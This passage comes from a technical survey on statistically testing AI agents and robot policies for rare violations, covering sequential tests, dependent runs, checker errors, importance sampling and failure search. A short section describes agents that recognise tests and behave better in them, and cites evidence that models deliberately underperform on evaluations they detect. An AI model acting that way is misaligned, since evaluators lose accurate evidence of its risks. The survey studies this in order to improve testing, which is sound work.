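where X is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean run, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the gambler makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/ε is then at most ε, however long the game lasts. Once the gambler has 20 coins, the tester can reject the claim with an error probability of 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same inequality for audits in which earlier results determine the next test case.

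The clean test is the largest possible bet, λ = 1/(1 − p\*). A violation takes all the money, and each clean run multiplies it by 1/(1 − p\*). For p\* = 0.01, the gambler reaches 20 coins after 299 clean runs. With λ = 0.909, a violation takes 90% of the money, and reaching 20 coins takes 332 clean runs. This is the passing side of the SPRT for 0.001 against 0.01, with the stricter boundary. A gambler who spreads the money evenly over all values of λ between 0 and 1 needs 454 clean runs, but does not have to choose a p₀ in advance. To get a confidence sequence, the tester plays one such game against each possible value of p and discards the values whose gamblers reach the target.

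*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checked a betting test by simulating agents that succeeded in exactly 80% of their missions, so certifying them as better than 80% would be an error. In 8,000 simulated series of 500 missions each, the worst of six bet sizes produced this error 4.71% of the time, within the allowed 5%. In another demonstration, the test certified an agent after 14 missions, and the certificate remained valid despite 340 later failures in a row. This is because the mathematics assumes a constant success probability p. A tester who saw those failures should conclude that something had changed.

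### Software that reused its error budget

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found the optional-stopping mistake in much of the research on this kind of model checking. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines the next state. The methods they reviewed estimate every transition probability from samples, calculate bounds on the best chance of reaching a goal under any policy (rather than one fixed policy), and collect more samples if the bounds are too far apart.

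Most of these methods reused the full error probability in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Kueffner and colleagues cite six papers that did this and one that instead halved the error probability each round, although its original code did not do so properly. They prove that, for some values of p, an endless series of the usual kinds of interval is certain to include at least one that is wrong.

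The published results may still be correct despite the flawed proof. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the existing programs failed reliably, because their Hoeffding bound is so conservative. This also makes the programs slow. On 16 standard models, the corrected version of the older method needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model. The best new method overall needed 1.3 times as many as the best method for each model, so it used roughly 38 times fewer samples than the corrected older method.

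Confidence sequences account for only part of this improvement. The older sample-and-solve procedure scored 5.9 instead of 50 when it used Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better schedule of checks. The rest came from confidence sequences and updating the bounds after every sample.

Programs that estimate a single probability have a similar weakness. In the survey by Budde and colleagues, only two of ten tools have a sound default for intervals of a given width. Those two are sound because they calculate the number of runs in advance from the Okamoto bound and never stop early. Most of the others recalculate an ordinary interval as runs come in and stop once it is narrow enough.

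This fails even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. They are narrower when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, so the test tends to stop when that rate happens to be extreme. Budde and colleagues suggest a two-step alternative, in which the tester uses part of ε to estimate a rough range for p, then calculates a fixed number of further runs from the least favourable value in that range.

### Robot policies

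Early stopping is especially valuable for physical robots, where every run takes time and labour. Researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 hardware trials each (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, *AnyRank*, 2026). *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) replaces the fixed batch with a rule for deciding after each pair of trials whether to stop, while limiting the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential comparisons saved 25% to 35% of simulated runs, or about 500 to 700. Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks could save more.

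Badithela and colleagues rank several policies at once. Their method gives each pair of policies a share of the error probability and, once it has decided a pair, reassigns that pair's share to the undecided ones. On four robot policies, this took about half as many trials as keeping each pair's share fixed. Both methods could stop early, so the saving came from reassigning the shares. The saving was smaller in simulated data, where a complete ranking took 1,554 trials instead of 1,683 for five policies, and 3,259 instead of 5,191 for ten.

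### Language-model agents

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the SPRT to test whether an agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, a fixed-size test needs about 109 trials. The paper reports that the SPRT needs 52 trials on average if the rate is still 90%, and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The figure of 34 seems to be a mistake, since Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases. The SPRT therefore needs about half as many trials as the fixed-size test, whether or not the agent has got worse.

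Researchers have also applied confidence sequences to benchmark scores. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses older models' results to choose which questions to ask a new one, and its intervals remain valid even if those results predict the new model's performance poorly. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) stops testing a game-playing agent once the interval for its average payoff is narrow enough. As with any average reward, the tester must first state the largest possible payoff.

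Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask when a developer can stop looking for new kinds of failure. They calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new kind, which the Good–Turing method also estimates. This probability falls during the test because each new kind is added to the list of known ones. A gambler who bet from the start that it was already low would lose nearly everything on the early discoveries. Li and colleagues therefore divide the money among bets that begin at different times, so some remains when discoveries become rare.

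One test of this method used about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. At most 21% of the sessions contained a failure. Even so, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, because the failures were spread over many rare categories. The upper limit on that chance was still tighter than a Good–Turing limit designed for checking the data only once.

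Checking thousands of sessions for failures also takes a lot of resources. To reduce this, one test used a language model to label most sessions and a more reliable check on a random sample. The number of reliable labels fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. Whether this saves resources overall depends on how much a session requires compared with a reliable check.

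## When runs are not independent or not representative

Every run count so far assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability of satisfying the property. The counts also assume that the test conditions match the deployment, that the checker judges each run correctly and that every run ends. If any of these assumptions fails, a test with a nominal 5% error probability can miss a bad policy most of the time.

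### Many runs on few layouts

Suppose a delivery robot works in randomly furnished rooms, and 2% of the layouts always make it hit something. If a tester runs it once in each of 300 random layouts, the chance of missing the fault is 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%. If the tester instead runs it 30 times in each of ten random layouts, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, because the first run in a layout already shows whether that layout has the fault.

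Repeats help a little if the bad layouts cause a collision only half the time:

| Layouts × runs in each | Chance of a miss if 2% of layouts always cause a violation | Chance of a miss if they do so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 150 × 2 | 4.8% | 10% |
| 60 × 5 | 30% | 31% |
| 10 × 30 | 82% | 82% |

It is therefore best to use as many layouts as possible, with one exception. If the robot will only ever work in ten particular rooms, and equally often in each, thirty runs in each room are at least as likely to expose a fault as 300 runs in rooms picked at random from the ten.

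Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size. Let m be the number of runs per layout and ρ the intra-cluster correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between layouts. Then

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 1, the 300 runs in ten layouts count as ten independent runs. Kaur applies the formula to test prompts, which people often write as variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the nominal number. A tester must run at least some layouts more than once to estimate ρ, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends running each task several times to separate differences between tasks from inconsistency on one task.

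Even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of language models on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation was 0.001, but this nearly halved the effective number of questions. For one pair, a few subjects accounted for most of the difference between the models, and the effective number of questions was 31.5 times smaller than the actual number. *GYROval* (2026) gave language models 225 short scenarios, thirty times each, at temperature 0. The repeats were nearly identical, so treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

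Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the clean-test formula gives only a rough approximation. Take a policy with p = 0.01, ten layouts with thirty runs each, and ρ = 0.1. The effective sample size is 77, so the formula gives a 46% chance of seeing no violation. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets p vary smoothly between layouts and gives 26%. If the risk is 11% in 9% of the layouts and zero in the rest, ρ is about the same but the chance is 40%. All three figures are far above the 5% for independent runs.

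Sometimes all the runs belong to one cluster because they share a map, a server or a simulator with a bug. A formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of human ratings of chatbots, gives the number of runs needed for the precision of k₀ independent ones:

$$k=\frac{k_0(1-\rho)}{1-k_0\rho}$$

For k₀ = 299 and ρ = 0.002, this is 743 runs. If ρ is 1/299 or more, no number of runs is enough. The tester can't detect the problem from the results, because the shared condition never changes during the test.

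Reports do not always make clear what the tester counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which says that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, so the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response from the published figures, even though individual responses are what users receive.

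### Reused seeds and leftover state

If the policy and the simulator take all their randomness from a seed, runs with the same seed are identical. A tester who starts eight parallel workers with the same seeds and gets 40 runs from each has 320 results but only 40 different runs. A policy with a failure probability of p = 0.01 then has a 67% chance of passing with no failures, instead of the 4% chance it would have over 320 independent runs.

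Reusing seeds on purpose can help compare two policies, because both then face the same random conditions. But if developers test every new version on the same 299 seeds and keep changing the policy until it passes, they have selected a policy that does well on those seeds, so the final test needs new ones.

One run can also affect the next by leaving something behind, such as a drained battery, a full disk or notes in an agent's memory. GS and colleagues avoided this by resetting their simulator before each run and drawing a new starting state and new noise. When an expert attacks a language model with a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or seed and nothing carried over.

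Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such dependence. The overall violation probability is still p, but a violation is followed by another with probability λ. The chance of k clean runs is then

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{k-1}$$

For p = 0.01, the cost is:

| Chance that another violation follows (λ) | Chance that 299 runs are clean | Runs needed for a 5% chance |
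|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent runs) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | 591 |
| 90% | 73% | 2,956 |
| 100% | 99% | No number is enough |

The overall rate is the same in every row, but with a higher λ the violations come in longer, rarer streaks that a test can more easily miss.

A slight doubt about independence can outweigh a long clean record. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao considered assessors who were 60% to 83% confident beforehand that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and who allowed a 5% chance that failures cluster. Under the least favourable prior consistent with these beliefs, confidence rose at first as clean tests accumulated, then fell towards zero. After enough clean tests, the most pessimistic explanation is that the tests are too easy or that the checker doesn't work. They add that a system with no failures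 can inspire less confidence than one with some.

This result depends on priors that give no weight to the possibility that the system is flawless. Salako and Zhao report that, in preliminary work, a clean record was much stronger evidence when assessors allowed for that possibility. A tester can also address the doubt by planting a known fault and checking that the test finds it.

### Different conditions in deployment

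A passed test limits the violation probability only under the conditions the tester sampled. As Kaur points out, a situation that almost never occurs in the test might occur in almost every deployed run, so the test alone puts no limit on p in deployment. Limiting it requires a further assumption about how deployment conditions relate to test conditions. For example, if no situation is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, p is at most five times as high. The 299 clean runs that rule out 1% in the test then rule out 5% in deployment.

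GS and colleagues measured how much conditions can matter. They took the robot policies they had already tested without noise and added random errors to the sensor readings or to the actions. Noise of "5%" here means errors scaled to 5% of the range of each reading or action. These are the failure rates of the three policies trained with TRPO-Lag, from 10,000 runs per setting with normally distributed noise:

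| Condition | Walker | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 5% action noise | 13.1% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| 10% action noise | 36.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 5% sensor noise | 92.0% | 74.1% | 38.9% |
| 10% sensor noise | 92.0% | 83.4% | 67.4% |

With 5% sensor noise, the point robot's failure rate rose from 2.9% to 38.9%, mostly because the robot missed the goal more often. Another million runs without noise would not have revealed this. If one deployed run in ten had this much noise, the overall failure rate would be about 6.5%, more than twice the tested figure.

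The type of noise also matters. In another experiment, GS and colleagues limited the error in each reading to at most 0.06, and the point robot still failed in only 2.9% of runs. Although they call this noise adversarial, it probably caused few failures because the limit was an absolute number, which would make the errors much smaller than if it were a share of the sensor's range.

It is hard to predict which changes will do harm. When GS and colleagues rearranged the car's surroundings, the PPO policy's failure rate rose from 19.5% to 90.9% for changes they called mild, but only to 68.3% for changes they called hard. The other three car policies also did worse in the mild layouts than in the hard ones. Delaying each action by five time steps even reduced the TRPO-Lag car's failure rate slightly, from 4.6% to 4.2%.

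Noise can make an unsafe policy look safe. The PPO walker exceeded its safety limit in 97.5% of noise-free runs but in none of the runs with 5% sensor noise, because it no longer walked properly. It failed at its task in 86% of the noisy runs.

Kaur found a similar mismatch in tests of language models. The prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries, by two measures of textual similarity. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the prompts differ from real attacks.

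### Updated policies and agents that recognise a test

Editing an agent's instructions or switching to a new model behind the same web address can change p, just as retraining can, and the old clean runs do not bound the new value. Salako and Zhao's model assumes a constant failure probability, so it cannot represent updates either.

When a policy is updated, a tester using a simulator may only have to repeat some of the runs. If the new policy, given the same seed, chooses the same action at every step of a recorded run, its run would have been identical, so the tester only needs to repeat the runs where it chooses differently. This works only if the developers did not use the recorded runs to design the update.

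A language-model agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose it would violate the property in 1% of runs but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. The violation rate in testing is then 0.1%, and the 299-run test misses the fault 74% of the time. This example is optimistic because it assumes that the agent recognises each test independently of the others. If all the test runs share an obvious clue, such as an invented company name, the agent may recognise every one of them, in which case more runs will not help.

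Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and doubts that combining several kinds of test would solve the problem. If a model settles on one strategy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that choice, which limits what the tests can reveal together. Kaur acknowledges that this argument is not a proof.

One partial check is to run the test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the unwanted behaviour, and measure how often the behaviour appears. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The control can mislead, because a reference model that does not hide its behaviour is easier to catch than one that does.

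### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker, whether a program, a person or another model, may overlook some violations. If it catches a share s of them, the tester sees violations at a rate of sp, so the run count becomes

$$k\ge\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln(1-s\,p^{*})}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{s\,p^{*}}$$

For p\* = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the number of runs needed rises from 299 to 373 if the checker catches 80% of violations, to 598 if it catches half, and to 2,995 if it catches a tenth.

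The formula assumes that each violation has the same chance s of being caught. If the checker catches every collision but no data leaks, extra runs will not reveal the leaks. The tester can estimate s by planting violations. If the checker catches 59 out of 59, the clean-test formula gives 95% confidence that s is at least 95%, provided the planted violations are no easier to spot than real ones.

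False positives, by contrast, can make a good policy fail. If the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of clean runs, a flawless policy fails the 299-run test 26% of the time, and at 1% it fails 95% of the time. The simplest remedy is to have a person review every flagged run, which takes little work because few runs are flagged. This review cannot find violations that the checker missed.

If nobody can review the flagged runs, the tester has to allow for a known rate of false positives. Suppose the checker catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. It flags 1% of runs from a flawless policy and 1.79% of runs from a policy with p = 0.01. Telling the two policies apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 2,300 runs.

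Loosening the definition of a violation to include borderline cases can make a test more feasible, because violations become more frequent and more frequent events take fewer runs to rule out. But a failed test may then mean only that the policy produces borderline cases.

### "Never" and "eventually"

The Frozen Lake properties had a limit of 100 moves, so every run had a definite result. Without a limit, a finite run may not have one. It can disprove "the agent never falls into a hole" but cannot prove it, because the agent might fall on the next move. It can prove "the agent eventually reaches the goal" but cannot disprove it while the goal remains reachable. No finite run can prove or disprove "the agent keeps returning to its charger forever".

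Kueffner and colleagues use a coin to illustrate the difficulty. Someone tosses it until it lands heads, and we want the probability that it ever does. The answer is 1 if the chance of heads on each toss is above zero, however slightly, and 0 otherwise. A run of 1,000 tails is certain if heads is impossible, but it would also happen 99.9% of the time if the chance of heads were one in a million. The tosses can therefore show that heads is rare, but not whether it is impossible, which is what determines the answer. Limiting the tosses to 100 removes the problem, because a tiny chance of heads then changes the answer only slightly.

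A lower bound on the transition probabilities also solves it. If we know that every possible outcome of a toss has probability at least 0.01, then 299 tails are enough to conclude, with an error probability of 5%, that heads is impossible. This is the clean-test formula applied to a single step instead of a run.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents a practical method based on this assumption. Even on some systems with 12 states, an earlier method with a similar guarantee would have needed longer than the age of the universe to make its first update. The new method often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. The paper also reviews other possible assumptions, including that the tester knows which transitions are possible, or knows the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for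 the system's starting state to stop affecting its behaviour. But calculating the mixing time is at least as hard as answering the original question.

The more efficient methods of Kueffner and colleagues start from a list of possible transitions. A tester without this list first has to learn it, which uses part of the allowed error probability and again requires a lower bound.

A known lower bound on positive transition probabilities is realistic for some systems, such as chemical reactions, which Ashok and colleagues mention and whose rates people usually know within limits. Such a bound is much less realistic for a language-model agent, which may give thousands of possible next words a tiny but positive probability. With a bound of one in a million, ruling out a single transition would take about three million visits to the same state.

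Esparza and Grande (2023), in *Black-Box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems*, need no such bound because their goal is easier. They try to find a run that violates the property, if such runs have a positive probability, rather than show that none exists. The tester can restart the system at any time but sees only part of each state and doesn't know how many states there are.

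Suppose a warning light should eventually stay off, so a run violates the property if the light keeps coming on forever. It is difficult to decide when to give up on a run. One rule is to run the system in blocks of 2n steps after the n-th restart. At the end of each block, the tester looks at the second half of the whole run so far and restarts if the light was off throughout that half. After the fourth restart, for example, the tester checks the last 4 steps at step 8, the last 8 at step 16 and the last 12 at step 24.

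If the light has gone off for good, the second half of the run will eventually contain no warning, and the tester will restart. If the light keeps coming on, an unlucky gap may still end the run early, but the blocks grow with every restart, so such gaps become less and less likely to end a violating run. Esparza and Grande prove that, for any system with finitely many states and a positive probability of violation, the restarts eventually stop with probability 1, and the run that continues is a violation.

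The tester never knows for certain that the last restart has happened, so Esparza and Grande stop when a run has continued for a very long time and report that run as a candidate. On a grid world with about 309,000 states, versions of their rule needed 293 to 486 steps on average before the last restart, while an earlier method that could see every state needed 26,361. On two other models, the earlier method was two to three times faster.

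They also tested protocols that let a crowd of simple agents reach a joint decision. In one faulty protocol, the rule found a violation after about 13,600 steps on average, although a specialised verification program had run out of time. The rule found no violations in a correct version of the protocol, but a finite search would also find none if violations were too rare to appear during it.

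## Violations too rare to find by repeated runs

For a threshold of one violation in a million runs, a test at ε = 0.05 needs 2,995,731 runs without a violation. Whether that many runs are practical depends on the system. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran several test methods for 12 hours each on the same server. Random testing completed 626,885 runs of MountainCar, a toy control task, but only 2,377 runs of the driving simulator CARLA. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling, and 110,000 runs took about 77 hours. For language-model agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

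Run rates vary too much between physical robots to give one typical figure, so the table assumes one run per minute, day and night. That is optimistic, although *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests real robots around the clock with little human help.

| System | Speed or price | Three million runs |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 626,885 runs in 12 hours | 2.4 days |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 runs in 77 hours | 87 days |
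| CARLA | 2,377 runs in 12 hours | 1.7 years |
| One physical robot | one run per minute (assumed) | 5.7 years |
| Language-model agent | $1.84 per run | $5.5 million |

Extra machines shorten the wait but do not reduce the total cost. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to evaluate one agent on eight benchmarks, so $5.5 million would pay for nearly 7,000 such evaluations. At a threshold of one in a billion, every figure is a thousand times larger, and even MountainCar takes six and a half years.

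### The argument from life-critical software

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that aircraft and reactor software needs. Such software is usually required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. At ε = 0.05, a failure-free test takes three times as long.

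Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault before reaching the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be justified scientifically.

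Slow systems are an exception if testers can run them quickly. If a system receives one input per day in service but handles a test input in 0.1 seconds, the expected test time to a failure drops to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much, because slow systems usually do more work per input and someone has to check each answer. Policies can sometimes be run this quickly in simulation, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

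Finding violations too rare to appear in repeated runs requires something that a black-box tester lacks, such as control over the starting conditions, access to the policy's action probabilities or a model of the environment.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability that a deployed run starts in condition x, and f(x) the chance of a violation from there. The tester picks starting conditions with different probabilities, Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

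$$p=\sum_x P(x)f(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs that start according to Q, in which each violation counts P(x)/Q(x) times. The estimate from k runs is therefore

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,X_i$$

where X_i is 1 if run i violates the property and 0 otherwise. It is correct on average, provided that Q gives some probability to every condition that can lead to a violation.

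Suppose a delivery robot meets an icy ramp on one trip in 10,000 and falls on 10% of those trips, but never falls elsewhere. Its violation probability is 0.00001. The tester puts ice on the ramp in half of 1,000 test trips, so each icy trip has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of the 500 icy trips end in a fall, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001. The estimate's standard deviation is about 14% of the true value. It would take 5.3 million ordinary trips to get the same precision.

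Suppose there is a second danger that the tester doesn't know about. A door closes on the robot on one trip in 50,000, and the robot always falls when this happens. The true violation probability is now 0.00003, but the 1,000 test trips have only a 1% chance of including a closing door. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate is still about 0.00001, a third of the true value, and its small apparent error makes it look trustworthy. If the door does close once, that fall has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.002, nearly 70 times too high. The method is correct on average because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but that doesn't make a single test accurate.

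The same thing happens with automatic methods that learn where to sample. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-dimensional problem with three separate failure regions. One sampler missed the third region while adapting, and its estimates were clearly biased. A sampler that spread its attempts more widely did better.

A common precaution is to mix the original distribution into Q, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when it estimates the error rates of language models. If a share λ of the runs comes from P, no weight can exceed 1/λ. This limits how much one unexpected violation can change the estimate, but it doesn't make such a violation more likely to appear. The robot test already had such a mixture, since half its trips were nearly ordinary. Those 500 trips can rule out other dangers only if they occur on more than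 about 0.6% of trips.

### Changing the policy's own choices

A tester can also change the probabilities of the policy's actions. The weight of a run is then the product, over all its steps, of each action's original probability divided by its new one. These products can become so extreme that a few runs dominate the estimate. Over 100 steps, ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800 and ratios of 0.9 to about 0.00003.

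In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied weighted sampling to single answers by language models. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To keep these ratios moderate, they could mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the 10,000 drawn by ordinary sampling, and the two sets of estimates largely matched.

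Some of the estimated probabilities are far too small to check with 10,000 samples. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one harmful question was 5 × 10⁻¹². The most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised this to 0.0015. Even if the first figure is right, it is a poor guide to what happens when users ask the same thing in their own words.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead and apply their method to whole sequences of an agent's actions. They tested it on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, and compared each result with an independent estimate. Both methods need access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send requests to a commercial agent cannot use them.

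For robots, the practical appeal is fewer physical trials. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 runs. Observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs, while the budget for the real robot might be 50. The paper predicts "a handful of failures" from those 50 runs, but at the stated rate, 50 runs would produce no failures 98% of the time.

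### Multilevel splitting

Splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely. Suppose a robot can fall down a staircase only after entering the corridor beside it and then coming within a metre of the top step. The probability of a fall is

$$P(\text{fall})=P(\text{corridor})\times P(\text{edge}\mid\text{corridor})\times P(\text{fall}\mid\text{edge})$$

Suppose a robot has a 0.01 probability of entering a corridor, a 0.01 probability of reaching the edge once it is in the corridor, and a 0.01 probability of falling once it is at the edge. A fall then happens on average once in a million runs. The tester starts 10,000 runs and saves the simulator's state whenever the robot enters the corridor, which happens about 100 times. The next 10,000 runs start from randomly chosen saved states, and about 100 of them reach the edge. A third batch starts from states saved at the edge.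 The tester estimates the probability of a fall by multiplying the fraction of first-batch runs that entered the corridor, the fraction of second-batch runs that reached the edge, and the fraction of third-batch runs that ended in a fall.

If the saved states at each stage are equally dangerous, these 30,000 partial runs give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 17% of the true value. Ordinary testing would need about 34 million runs to match that precision. In practice some saved states are more dangerous than others, and runs that share a history are not independent, so the saving is smaller. The simulator must also be able to restore a saved state and continue with fresh randomness. The estimate omits falls that bypass the chosen stages, such as those caused by a motor failing elsewhere on the stairs.

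In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to text. They generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They then add copies in promising groups and remove some from crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, one unfinished answer with weight 0.001 can become ten copies with weight 0.0001 each. The final estimate is correct on average no matter how the groups are chosen.

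The choice still matters a great deal for precision. In one experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 0.0000124. Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples, with which ordinary sampling would find no toxic story 84% of the time:

| Way of grouping unfinished stories | Share of estimates that were zero | Efficiency relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
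| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By the model's activations, later by toxicity (best version) | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity nearly eliminated estimates of zero, but the estimates were less precise than those from ordinary sampling because a few were much too high and many were too low. Even the best version was only as precise as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples. The reference probability is also uncertain, since it corresponds to just 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 samples.

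*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activations of small language models, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The method samples from a fitted approximation of the activations, so its results depend on how good the fit is. It usually had the smallest errors when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, as they might before a dangerous deployment, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

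### Searching for failures

Many testers first want to find a failure so that they can study and fix it. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 runs. It had trained for only 300,000 runs, so it had produced too few falls to show which starting positions were dangerous. Earlier versions of the policy had fallen often, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those falls to predict the risk of each starting position. They then repeatedly drew a batch of positions and tested the one the network rated riskiest.

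A search using a trained predictor found a fall after a median of 33 runs across five humanoid policies, instead of 110,000. The search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, it needed 5 runs instead of 1,000.

The 33 runs do not give the probability of a fall, because the search deliberately chose dangerous positions. To estimate that probability, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor for importance sampling. They show that the most efficient scheme picks positions in proportion to their natural frequency times the square root of their risk, so if two positions are equally common and one has four times the risk, it is picked twice as often. The estimate took about 15,000 runs to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for ordinary testing. This made it 34 times faster than ordinary testing,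 whereas the search found a failure about 3,000 times faster. Both results rely on the final policy failing in roughly the same situations as its predecessors.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for dangerous situations without using the policy. In Super Mario Bros., a program searches for a sequence of moves that completes the level, backtracking whenever Mario dies. The tester then places the trained agent just before the fatal branches and checks whether it survives. The safest agent failed about 10% of these tests and the least safe about 38%.

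These failure rates are measured from chosen positions, so they leave out the probability that the agent reaches those positions. If an agent reaches such a position in one game in 1,000 and then dies 38% of the time, that position contributes 0.00038 to the agent's violation probability, while a position it never reaches contributes zero.

In later comparisons, the failure rate depended strongly on the search method. Kang and colleagues tested the same walking-robot policy with five search methods and with random testing. The share of test cases that exposed a valid crash ranged from 1.04% to 5.56%. Random testing had a rate of 1.81%, but it found more distinct crashes in 12 hours than all but one of the search methods, largely because it was fast. In the CARLA driving simulator, the method that found the most crashes found only two broad types, while random testing found about six.

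The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions as each other, so one method finding nothing is weak evidence that no crashes exist. One search method used by Uesato and colleagues replayed every starting position that had caused a fall during training. It found no falls for one of the five humanoid policies, because that policy had learned to handle those positions while still falling from others. To turn an empty search into a bound on p, a tester would need to know how likely the search was to find a violation in any policy with a violation probability above p\*, but search methods seldom come with such a figure.

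### Exact computation

If the tester has a complete model of the environment, there is no need to sample. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combine the model with the policy's action probabilities. In their small example, the policy chooses "up" in the first state with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to the second state with probability 0.2. This route therefore has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. In general, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ is

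$$T(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathrm{Tr}(s,a,s')$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′.

Let v(s) be the chance of an eventual violation from state s. It is 1 in a violating state, 0 where a violation is no longer possible, and otherwise

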